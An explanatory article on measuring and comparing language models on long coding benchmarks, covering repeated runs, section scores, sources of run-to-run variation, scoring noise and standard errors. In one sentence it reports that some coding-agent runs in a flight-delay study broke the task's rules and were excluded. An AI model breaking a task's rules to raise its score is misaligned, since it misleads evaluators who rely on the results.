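# Comparing frontier language models on long coding tasks: repeated runs, section scores and sample sizes

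## What is compared: long coding tasks, runs and scores

Language models can now carry out software projects that take hours or days. A person describes the program, and the model plans, writes and tests it, using tools to edit files and run commands. Researchers and companies compare models by giving them the same job and scoring the programs they deliver. But a model rarely delivers the same program twice. Even with the same description and starting point, it makes different choices along the way, and the second program can be much better or worse than the first.

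This variation can be larger than the differences between models. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) ran fourteen models eight times on each of the 26 engineering tasks in *OWE-Bench*. The second-, third- and fourth-placed models scored within 3 points of one another on a 100-point scale. For each of those three, the best of eight attempts at a task averaged 14 to 17 points above the model's own mean. The best of eight is an extreme, but if scores follow a bell curve, these figures imply that two ordinary attempts by one model at one task differ by about 11 to 13 points, roughly four times the gap between the models.

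### Long-horizon tasks

Researchers call a job of this size a long-horizon task. The term has no agreed definition in hours, and it matters more that early decisions constrain many later steps. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), for example, gives the model one requirements document and an empty folder. The model has to choose the structure of a Python library, write modules that fit together, and package the library so it installs. It can write each function competently and still fail because it loses track of how the parts connect or stops too soon. Older tests give models little chance to fail in these ways because their tasks are smaller. Datacurve, the company behind the DeepSWE benchmark, reports that the average change in the popular SWE-Bench Pro is 120 lines of code, compared with 668 lines for the reference solutions to DeepSWE's tasks.

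FrontierSWE, a benchmark from the company Proximal, has tasks that are among the longer ones. Its second version dates from September 2026 and has 34 tasks, according to *FrontierSWE (v2)*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. One task is to reimplement git, the version-control program, in the programming language Zig. Others involve decoding speech from magnetic recordings of brain activity or training a model to forecast the weather. Each model makes five attempts at each task. An attempt may last up to 20 hours and earns a score from 0 to 100 percent. A model's main score is the mean of its five attempts, averaged over all 34 tasks, and the leaderboard also gives the best and worst of the five. On the benchmark's first version, models worked for an average of 11 hours per task, according to Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub*.

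Models can finish some coding tasks in hours that would take a human engineer weeks. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with the evaluation organization METR, a model has to rebuild a program that it can run but whose source code it cannot see. One target is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it almost perfectly in 14 hours, for $251.

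### Configurations, runs and drafts

A model needs a *harness* to work on a long coding task. The harness is the program that gives the model tools, manages its context (the text it can take into account at one time) and decides when it continues or stops. The model, its harness, its reasoning effort and its budget together make up a *configuration*. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts, and the budget limits its time, money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A benchmark scores the configuration, even when the leaderboard shows only the model's name.

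The same model can score very differently in different harnesses. In *Zero2Repo*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had models rebuild 17 open-source projects from written specifications. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 in the Codex harness and 12 in OpenCode, another harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 in OpenCode and 11 in Claude Code. Each figure comes from a single attempt per project, so some of each three-project gap may be luck, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

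Benchmark makers deal with this in different ways. Proximal runs every model in one minimal harness, "proximus", at maximum reasoning effort. For FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried each model at every available reasoning effort and published the result from the best setting, as described in *Introducing FrontierCode*. This is fair to models that do worse when they reason for longer, but it slightly inflates scores, because the highest of several noisy averages tends to be high partly by luck. Models with more effort settings have more chances of a lucky score.

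A *run* is one independent attempt by a configuration at a task, with no files, notes or conversation carried over from earlier runs. Some authors call this a trial, attempt or rollout. If a model uses a second session to improve its first program, both sessions count as one run. Counting them as two would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The code that a run delivers is called a *draft*, though some runs deliver none. Of the 306 runs in Zero2Repo, 28 hit the two-hour limit and 19 ended without a submission, and all of these scored zero. For DeepSWE, Epoch AI also counts a timeout as a failure but excludes runs that failed because of a fault at the model's provider. Such rules are part of a score's definition, because a configuration that often fails to finish can score reasonably well or poorly depending on them.

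### From a draft to a score

The simplest scoring rule is pass or fail. Yang and colleagues give a draft credit only if it passes every hidden test, so a draft that passed 505 of 507 scored zero. MirrorCode uses the same rule, so the best versions of gotree, which passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, do not count as solutions. The rule is clear and hard to dispute, but it gives a draft with one small defect the same score as an empty folder.

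Graded scoring keeps more of the information. A *section score* is the marks a draft earns on one named part of a task, such as its core algorithm or its interface. The *total score* is the weighted sum of the section scores. Lu and colleagues use a similar approach. For each task, maintainers of open-source projects wrote a list of weighted criteria, such as correct behavior, useful tests and readable code. A draft's score is the weighted share of the criteria it satisfies, but a draft that fails any criterion the maintainers marked as a "blocker" gets zero. Section scores differ from the per-domain scores on the FrontierSWE leaderboard, which average whole tasks of one type and so cannot show which part of a draft was weak.

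The following example illustrates these terms with invented numbers. A task has four sections worth 100 points in total. Three successive releases of one model family, called *generations*, attempt it in the same harness with the same effort and budget.

| Section | Points available | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core algorithm | 40 | 26 | 31 | 30 |
| Control logic | 30 | 20 | 20 | 24 |
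| Interface | 15 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Tests and documentation | 15 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 62 | 66 | 71 |

Each entry is a true mean, the score a generation would average over an unlimited number of runs. For every generation, the standard deviation of a single run's total is 10 points. If the totals are normally distributed, two runs of generation 1 differ by about 11 points on average, which is more than the 9-point improvement from generation 1 to generation 3.

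### How many runs current benchmarks use

The true means are known only in constructed examples, so evaluators estimate them from a limited number of runs. They differ in how they divide their effort between tasks and repetitions. *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used three runs on each of 36 tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours, while Cole and colleagues chose eight runs on fewer tasks.

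| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs per task | Runs per configuration | Score of one run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 | 34 | 5 | 170 | Graded | Epoch AI |
| OWE-Bench | 26 | 8 | 208 | Graded | Cole and colleagues |
| AutoLab | 36 | 3 | 108 | Graded | Xu and colleagues |
| MirrorCode (leaderboard) | 30 | 3 | 90 | Pass or fail | Epoch AI |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 4 | 452 | Pass or fail | Epoch AI |
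| FrontierCode 1.x | 150 | 5 | 750 | Graded, zero if a blocker fails | Lu and colleagues |
| Zero2Repo | 17 | 1 | 17 | Pass or fail | Yang and colleagues |

MirrorCode's 30 tasks are 15 programs, each of which the model rebuilds in two programming languages, so they are less varied than 30 different programs would be. The FrontierCode row covers versions 1.0 and 1.1. Cognition's leaderboard now uses *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), whose reference solutions change 89 percent more lines of code than those of version 1.1.

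Run counts are low largely because long runs take so much time and money. At up to 20 hours per run, five runs on each of 34 FrontierSWE tasks can take a single model up to 3,400 hours. The MirrorCode leaderboard allows seven days per run, and a single run on one of the largest tasks, not held to that limit, took 19 days and cost $2,600. By contrast, Zero2Repo's leading configuration got through all 17 projects in 4 hours and 13 minutes, about 15 minutes each, for $81 in total. Repeated runs would have been cheap, at least for that configuration, and Yang and colleagues plan them for their next release.

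### Mean, standard deviation, standard error and interval

Suppose that generation 1 makes five runs at the constructed task, with total scores of 64, 48, 72, 56 and 70. The *mean* is the sum of the scores divided by their number, n:

mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Here it is 310 / 5 = 62. (Five real runs would seldom land exactly on the true mean, but the round number keeps the arithmetic simple.)

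The *run-to-run standard deviation* measures how far a typical run falls from that mean:

s = √[ Σ(xᵢ − mean)² / (n − 1) ]

The five scores differ from their mean of 62 by 2, −14, 10, −6 and 8. The squares of these differences add up to 400, dividing by 4 gives 100, and the square root is 10. The formula divides by n − 1 because scores tend to lie a little closer to their own average than to the true mean, so dividing by n would underestimate the scatter.

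The standard deviation of a pass-or-fail score is √[p(1 − p)], where p is the pass rate. A configuration that solves a task half the time has a standard deviation of 50 points on a 100-point scale, which is the largest possible.

The *standard error* is the typical error of the estimated mean:

standard error = s / √n

The standard error for the five runs is 10 / √5, or about 4.5 points. People often confuse it with the standard deviation. Twenty runs instead of five would halve the standard error to about 2.2 points. The standard deviation would stay near 10, because more runs give a better estimate of the average but don't make the next run's score more predictable.

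A *95 percent interval* turns the standard error into a range:

interval = mean ± 1.96 × standard error

This gives 62 ± 8.8, or roughly 53 to 71. If someone repeated the whole exercise many times and calculated a new interval each time, about 95 in 100 intervals would contain the true mean. The factor 1.96 comes from the bell curve and assumes that the standard deviation is known. Five runs give only a rough estimate of it, so the proper factor is 2.78, which widens the range to about 50 to 74. That range includes the true means of all three generations.

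The same formula can measure different kinds of uncertainty, depending on which scores go into it. Cole and colleagues also use 1.96 standard errors, but compute the standard error from the spread of a model's mean scores across 26 tasks, whereas the example uses the spread of run scores within one task. The right choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

### Three questions that need different evidence

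A team with one particular program to build needs only repeated runs of that task to find out which model is better at it. One run of each model is not enough. In the constructed example, with bell-shaped scatter, a single run of generation 1 beats a single run of generation 2 about 39 percent of the time, although generation 2 is truly 4 points better.

Someone choosing a model for a year of varied work needs results from many tasks that resemble that work, because models' strengths and weaknesses differ from job to job. Even a thousand runs of one task would not help much. On one Zero2Repo project, a library for reading and writing the data format YAML, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every test and GPT-6 Astra in Codex narrowly failed. Over all 17 projects, Astra solved 15 and Sonnet, in its better harness, solved 10. These are single runs, so the YAML result may be chance, but even a repeatable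 advantage on that library would be little evidence of how the models compare on the other 16 projects.

Another engineer may already have several finished drafts and need to choose one. The models' averages are a weak guide, since a draft from generation 1 of the constructed example outscores one from generation 3 about 26 percent of the time. The engineer can test the drafts directly, but the tests at hand may not cover what the program will encounter in use. When Cole and colleagues picked among eight drafts by their scores on the cases the model could see, they got only about half of the gain that a perfect choice would have brought.

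## Why identical runs give different results

Two runs of the same configuration often diverge within the first few words the model writes, because some steps are random and others depend on conditions that nobody holds fixed. Averaging over many runs reduces the effects of chance, but it doesn't remove influences that push every score in the same direction, such as a tight memory limit.

### Random choice of tokens

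A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software then converts the scores into probabilities and usually uses them to draw the next token at random. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, call this draw the clearest source of randomness within the model's own text generation.

A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the token's probability is

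pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the higher-scoring token comes up 73 percent of the time. At 0.5 this rises to 88 percent, and at 2 it falls to 62 percent. The formula divides by the temperature, so it can't be used at zero. At "temperature 0", the software always takes the top token instead of drawing one at random.

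Computers produce random numbers with a formula that repeats the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, the *seed*. Reusing the seed could in principle let an evaluator replay a run exactly, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that this works only if everything else stays the same, including the model version, the text in its context and the arithmetic. Fixing the seed doesn't stop a web page from changing or a connection from timing out. An evaluator would learn little even from a perfect replay, because it would reproduce only one of the many drafts that the configuration might deliver.

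### Rounding errors at temperature 0

Even at temperature 0, with no random draw, the same prompt can lead to different text. This happens because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, and to 0.6 if it adds the last two first.

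A model adds up huge quantities of numbers for every token, and the order of the additions can depend on how busy the server is. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the programs on their graphics chips split up long sums differently for different batch sizes. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parts, and *DiFR* (2025) says that other people's requests can affect which parts handle a token.

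Most of these tiny rounding differences have no effect, because the most likely token stays the same. But if two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can swap their order, and the rest of the text can then diverge, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains.

Engineers can remove this source of variation, but doing so slows the server. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab published chip programs whose results don't depend on batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that with these programs, the model Qwen3-8B gave bit-for-bit identical output 1,000 times. The server lost about 61.5 percent of its throughput, which the team behind the inference software SGLang later reduced to a loss of about 34 percent. This helps people who run an open model on their own hardware, but customers of a hosted model can't choose how the provider does its arithmetic.

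### From one token to a different program

In a chat, a different word often makes no difference to the answer. A coding agent is more sensitive to such differences because it works in a loop, which Hydari and Iqbal describe. The harness turns the model's text into an action, such as a search or an edit. The action produces an observation, such as a list of matching files, which becomes part of the context for the model's next output. Once two runs have taken different actions, they are in different situations. For example, one may have read a file that the other has not.

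Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, traced this process on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to resolve an issue from a real GitHub project. They tested three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Qwen3-32B, Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding (not the DeepSWE benchmark). They ran each model in two harnesses, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, at its developers' recommended temperature and at temperature 0. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs.

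The runs diverged almost immediately. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference between two runs came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were token 9 and token 32. Temperature 0 therefore delayed the divergence by only a few dozen tokens, in runs that averaged about 31 tool calls. A median of 56 would result if every token had a 1.2 percent chance of separating the runs. At that rate, the chance that two runs still match after 1,000 tokens is less than 1 in 200,000.

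In one pair of runs, a small difference in wording grew into a different result. The task was to change Django, a web framework, so that programmers could loop directly over its Paginator class, which divides long lists into pages. Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, wrote the same first 93 tokens in both runs. At token 94, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The "search" run then looked in a single file, which was the right one, but it inserted the new method in the wrong place, broke the syntax and failed. The "check" run searched the whole directory, examined the code more carefully and succeeded.

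The wording at token 94 may not have decided the outcome, since the two runs had many later chances to diverge. Testing this would require restarting many runs from each wording and comparing their success rates.

### How far apart the scores end up

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the pass rate, the percentage of tasks solved, for each of the ten benchmark runs. The table gives the mean of those ten pass rates, plus or minus their standard deviation.

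| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

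The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Each combination's best and worst pass rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a team that tested each model once could easily mistake luck for a modest improvement.

Temperature 0 didn't reduce the spread in any row, and in four of the six the spread was larger. Ten repeats estimate a standard deviation only to within about 25%, which is too imprecise to conclude that temperature 0 makes results less stable. But temperature 0 did lower DeepSWE-preview's pass rate, by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other. An evaluator who chooses it to make results reproducible may measure a worse configuration and still get different results from identical runs.

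These standard deviations look small because each describes an average over 500 tasks, so luck on one task partly cancels luck on another. Someone with one bug to fix faces more variation. If the tasks vary independently, the typical standard deviation of a single run on a single task is √500, or about 22, times larger, which is 16 to 40 points on a scale where failure is 0 and success is 100.

Bjarnason and colleagues did not test frontier models, and stronger models might vary less between runs. *EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. In its benchmark, a model builds 32 web applications, each through ten successive requests. After every request, an AI agent tests the application in a browser, and the results go into a Grade between 0 and 1. Nukrai and colleagues repeated the whole evaluation three times for seven closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.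 The standard deviation of the Grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5, 0.007 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.023 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.028 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.043 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

The two highest-scoring models of the seven also varied least between runs. Among the rest, higher-scoring models were not consistently steadier. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model than Opus 4.8, had a standard deviation of only 0.014. Three repeats also give only a rough estimate of the variation. If scores are normally distributed, a 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate.

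Again, the figures for a single job are larger. Nukrai and colleagues divide by n instead of n − 1, so their standard deviations are somewhat low. If the applications vary independently, correcting for that and scaling from 32 applications to one multiplies the figures by about 7. The Grade for one application would then have a standard deviation of about 0.03 with Fable 5 and 0.3 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

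Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured how much scores varied between identical runs of one task. They asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late, and ran each of six pairings of a harness and an open-weight model 52 times. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. After they excluded ten runs that broke the task's rules, the median pairing had a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst pairings.

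### Do longer tasks vary more?

Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more on longer tasks, because an early difference between runs has more time to grow. They infer this from how early the runs diverged, and did not compare the spread of results on short and long tasks.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, compared tasks of different lengths. They gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks that take a person anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours, and ran each model on each task three times in each of two harnesses. For each model, they divided the variance (the squared standard deviation) of success on tasks of 30 minutes or more by the variance on shorter tasks. The ratio was 2.37 to 2.60 for the four strongest models, but 0.26 for the weakest.

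Most of this pattern follows from the pass rates, so it is not good evidence that length makes strong models less predictable. Khanal and colleagues measured variance across tasks, not across repeated runs of one task, and the variance of a pass-or-fail score, p(1 − p), depends only on the pass rate. GLM-4.5 Air passed 90.7 percent of the shorter tasks and 72.7 percent of the longer ones. Those rates alone imply that the variance on longer tasks would be 2.35 times the variance on shorter ones, and the measured ratio was 2.37. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, fell from 18.2 to 4.9 percent, which implies a ratio of 0.31. Longer tasks are harder, so a strong model's pass rate falls toward 50 percent, where results vary most, while a weak model's falls toward zero, where they hardly vary.

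Graded scores could vary more or less between runs, depending on how the parts of a task are related. If a long task has many unrelated parts, good luck in one can offset bad luck in another, which makes the total steadier. If later parts depend on earlier ones, a single early mistake can lower the scores on all of them. The scoring rule can strengthen this effect. EvoWeb's Grade accounts for users who give up after a bad result, so a model that earns half marks on the first of ten requests and full marks on the rest gets 0.50, but it gets 0.95 if the half marks come on the last request instead.

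To settle the question, someone would need to repeat the same configuration many times on short and long tasks under the same graded scoring. None of these studies did that, so the claim is plausible but unproven.

### Memory, processors and time limits

The result of a run also depends on the computer where the agent works. A download may stall, or a test suite may hit a time limit because the machine is busy. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares six settings for memory and processor limits, using one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The strictest setting shut down a run as soon as it exceeded the task's recommended resources, while the loosest had no cap. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 percent under the strictest setting to 0.5 percent under the loosest, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage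 points.

Most of that improvement came from the model being able to use methods that needed more resources, rather than from preventing crashes. Raising the limit to three times the recommended resources cut errors to 2.1 percent but hardly changed the success rate, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Raising it further increased the success rate by almost 4 points, while errors fell by only 1.6 points.

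In one task, for example, which requires fitting a statistical model, some language models start by installing many data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The limit can therefore change which language model wins, and repeating the runs under the same limit will only reproduce the result.

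The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Increasing memory to five times the baseline raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, perhaps because its models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but has not measured this.

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with generous resources, then looked for a setting that didn't affect the scores. They also gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely reach. Version 4.0 produces fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

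### Changes at a hosted endpoint

Most evaluators reach a model through an *endpoint*, an internet address to which the harness sends its requests. The provider can change the software, hardware or routing behind that address without telling anyone or changing the model's name.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka kept their harness versions and model names constant, but they could not control what ran behind the endpoint. This mattered most when they compared runs of a larger model with runs of a smaller one from the day before. They checked for drift in two ways. The larger model's average scores in the first and second halves of its runs matched to four decimal places, and an earlier, smaller set of runs, which tested both models on the same day, showed a similar advantage for the larger one. A change at the endpoint therefore probably does not explain the difference, though they could not exclude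 it.

The evidence is clearer that the same model can score differently with different providers. Epoch AI ran several open models through a range of providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and found that every model's score varied by provider. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, while others returned empty answers or cut them off early. In one case the reasoning-effort setting never reached the provider correctly, so gpt-oss 120B performed the same at all three levels. An evaluator who doesn't read the error logs could mistake any of these faults for a weakness of the model. A failed request affects only one answer on GPQA-Diamond, but it can end a long coding run if the harness doesn't retry.

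### Noise in the scoring

The same draft can also get different scores. Some tests pass or fail depending on timing, and an AI judge picks its words at random like any other language model. Evaluators can measure this noise by scoring one draft several times and calculating the standard deviation of the results. If the scoring errors are unrelated to the quality of the drafts, the variances add up:

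(total standard deviation)² = (standard deviation between drafts)² + (scoring standard deviation)²

In the constructed example from the previous section, single runs had a standard deviation of 10 points. Suppose that rescoring the same draft gives a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard deviation between drafts is then √(100 − 16), or about 9.2 points. Averaging two independent scorings of every draft would reduce the scoring noise from 4 points to 2.8, but the total standard deviation would only fall from 10 to 9.6. Rescoring usually takes much less time than another run of several hours, but here it would make the comparison only slightly more precise.

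Scoring noise was negligible in the flight-delay study. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka reran some of the delivered programs from scratch, the scores changed by only about 0.0002, a fiftieth of the run-to-run standard deviation. Automatic tests are not always this reliable. Terminal-Bench's maintainers changed 28 tasks for version 2.1, and pass rates rose most where the old failures came from outdated dependencies, unsuitable resource limits or errors in the specification, according to Terminal-Bench (2026). For version 4.0, they fixed 19 tasks with unreliable tests or unclear specifications.

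AI judges can also disagree with people and with one another. Nukrai and colleagues compared 300 of their judge's verdicts with human ones, and 88 percent matched exactly. They then had three other models judge the same runs. The average Grade across eight coding models ranged from 0.457 to 0.579, depending on the judge. Each alternative judge reversed the order of only two or three of the 28 pairs of models, all among three models with nearly equal scores. But the gaps between models changed, with Fable 5 leading Kimi K3 by 0.010 under the original judge and by 0.065 under GPT-5.6 Terra.

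Some benchmarks now use several judges. Senior SWE-Bench, from the company Snorkel AI, assesses the quality of code as well as whether it works. In July 2026 Snorkel AI replaced its single judge with a panel of two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and began averaging their scores on each criterion. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, reports that the panel is more consistent when it judges the same code twice, but does not say by how much. Scores fell by about 4 percent on average. The spread between different pieces of code stayed about the same, so the panel did not become more consistent simply by giving everything similar scores. Using judges from two companies also reduces the risk that the scores favor models from one judge's maker. But averaging the scores won't reveal a bug that both judges miss.

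## Uncertainty from runs and uncertainty from tasks

A benchmark's average score is uncertain because the runs could have gone differently and because its makers could have picked other tasks. Repeated runs show how much luck affects a configuration's score on one task, but not whether it would do as well on a different task.

### The variance of a benchmark mean

Suppose a configuration makes K runs at each of N tasks. The score of run j at task i is then a sum of three parts:

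score = μ + tᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the configuration's true average over all tasks of this kind, which is usually what the evaluator wants to know. The term tᵢ is the difference between its true mean on task i and μ, and eᵢⱼ is the chance deviation of a single run from that task mean. The *task variance* is the variance of tᵢ across tasks, and the *run variance* is the variance of eᵢⱼ, averaged over tasks.

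Averaging the K runs at a task divides the run variance by K, but it leaves tᵢ untouched, because tᵢ is the same in every run. Averaging over N independently chosen tasks then divides everything by N:

variance of the benchmark mean = (task variance + run variance / K) / N

The standard error is the square root of this variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the formula for language models and treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population.

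Adding tasks reduces both terms, but adding runs per task reduces only the second, so a variance of (task variance) / N remains even with unlimited runs. Miller gives an example with pass-or-fail questions whose pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. The task variance is then 1/12 and the run variance 1/6. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions, with one run each, also cuts it by half, but takes half as many runs in total as running each original question four times.

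Lowering the temperature doesn't solve this problem. In another of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its chance of being right is again spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer, so the run variance disappears. But the model is then always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest, which triples the task variance from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is unchanged, and extra runs can no longer reduce it.

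### A worked example with 26 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues typically found a run-to-run spread of about 1.5 points over 500 tasks, which corresponds to about 34 points for one run at one task. On a benchmark of 26 such tasks, the average score would therefore vary by about 6.6 points (34 / √26) with one run per task, and by about 2.3 points (34 / √208) with eight.

Those figures cover only the variation between runs. For pass-or-fail scores, the run variance and the task variance add up to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so subtracting the run variance gives the task variance. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of the tasks in the R2E-Gym harness, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The total variance is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.226. The run variance is about 0.113, and the task variance happens to be the same. The table shows the standard errors, in points, for 26 tasks of this kind.

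| Runs per task | Error from runs | Error from tasks | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

Running each of the 26 tasks eight times costs eight times as much as running it once and reduces the standard error by a quarter. Running 52 tasks once each would reduce it to 6.6, the same level that unlimited runs of the original 26 tasks would approach.

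The split is approximate because the 1.5 points come from only ten repeats of the benchmark. Calculating the run variance within each task and then averaging over the tasks would give a much better estimate from the same data. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that, in a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from comparing the five overall averages had about 500 times the variance of the task-by-task estimate.

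### Which tasks the claim is about

Someone who cares only about the tasks in the benchmark can ignore the task variance. Wang gives the example of a driving test whose questions are all published in advance. But most people who read a leaderboard want to know how models would do on other tasks, and for them an interval based only on repeated runs is too narrow. According to Epoch AI, the DeepSWE leaderboard's confidence interval is a run-to-run interval, which describes how the average on the same 113 tasks would vary. Wang criticizes the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench for using run-to-run noise alone in its confidence intervals.

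A third calculation is common but fits neither purpose. It treats all the runs as independent, as if each were a separate task. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports four runs on each of 128 tasks for a small coding agent that solved 19.5 percent of its runs. Pooling these as 512 independent runs gives a standard error of √[p(1 − p) / 512], or 1.75 points. But the agent was very consistent. Over eight runs per task, it never solved 83 of the 128 tasks and always solved 10. The variation within tasks implies a run-to-run standard error of only 1.01 points.

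Based on the same figures, the standard error for new tasks of the same kind is about 3.0 points. The pooled formula therefore gives a standard error that is too large for these 128 tasks and too small for new ones, which is why Miller warns against it.

### OWE-Bench

OWE-Bench, which Cole and colleagues at the company Mercor published in November 2026, shows how the two kinds of uncertainty compare on very long tasks. Experts wrote its 26 tasks: eight in software engineering, five in physical engineering, six in machine learning and seven in scientific computing. In one, the model designs an electric aircraft, which a simulator then flies in 34 hidden conditions. In others, it speeds up a database or works out where a series of earthquakes occurred. Time limits range from 4 to 18 hours, with a median of 8.

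Each task starts from a working solution or another reference point, whose score is the baseline. The authors also set a ceiling, an estimate of the best attainable result. The reported score is

score = 100 × (result − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

with anything below 0 or above 100 cut off at those values. The fourteen models made 2,912 runs in all. One pass over the tasks allows a model 257 hours, so the whole experiment allowed nearly 29,000. A model's score is the mean of its eight runs at each task, averaged over the 26 tasks with equal weight.

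Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 54.6 points and a 95 percent interval of 46.2 to 63.0. GPT-6 Astra was second with 44.2 and an interval of 36.5 to 51.9. Each model had 208 runs, eight on each of 26 tasks, but the intervals are still wide because scores vary so much from task to task. Fable 5.2's interval implies that its mean scores on the 26 tasks have a standard deviation of about 22 points. Its scores on repeated runs of the same task have a standard deviation of roughly 10 points, judging by the gap between its best and average runs, so the mean of eight runs has a standard deviation of about 3.5. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so variation between runs accounts for only 2 or 3 percent of the variance among the task means.

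Cole and colleagues checked this with a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data to measure how much the results vary. Resampling runs as well as tasks changed the intervals by at most 0.3 points. According to the variance formula, a single run per task would have widened Fable 5.2's interval only from ±8.4 to about ±9.1. The extra runs were still useful for other purposes, such as measuring how good the best of several drafts is.

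None of these intervals account for how the tasks were selected. The formula assumes a random sample, but Cole and colleagues rejected a task in its current form if a frontier model's average score over three attempts got two-thirds of the way from the baseline to the ceiling. About 400 tasks passed the automated checks, and only 26 were included in the benchmark. They say that the scores therefore don't describe engineering work in general. They also acknowledge that filtering can disadvantage the models used for it, and they used several models to limit this effect. These included GPT-6 Astra but not Fable 5.2, which may have inflated Fable's lead somewhat.

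### Paired comparison

The intervals of Fable 5.2 and Astra overlap, which might suggest that the benchmark can't tell them apart. If the two scores were independent, the uncertainty of their difference would be

√(8.4² + 7.7²) ≈ 11.4

Fable's lead would then be 10.4 ± 11.4 points, an interval from −1.0 to 21.8 that includes zero. But both models attempted the same 26 tasks, so a *paired comparison* can calculate the standard error from the difference between the models on each task. Cole and colleagues' paired interval for the lead is 3.7 to 17.1 points, which excludes zero.

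An invented example with four tasks shows why pairing helps.

| Task | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 78 | 12 |
| 2 | 60 | 52 | 8 |
| 3 | 40 | 27 | 13 |
| 4 | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| Mean | 52.5 | 42.5 | 10 |
| Standard error | 14.9 | 14.3 | 1.5 |

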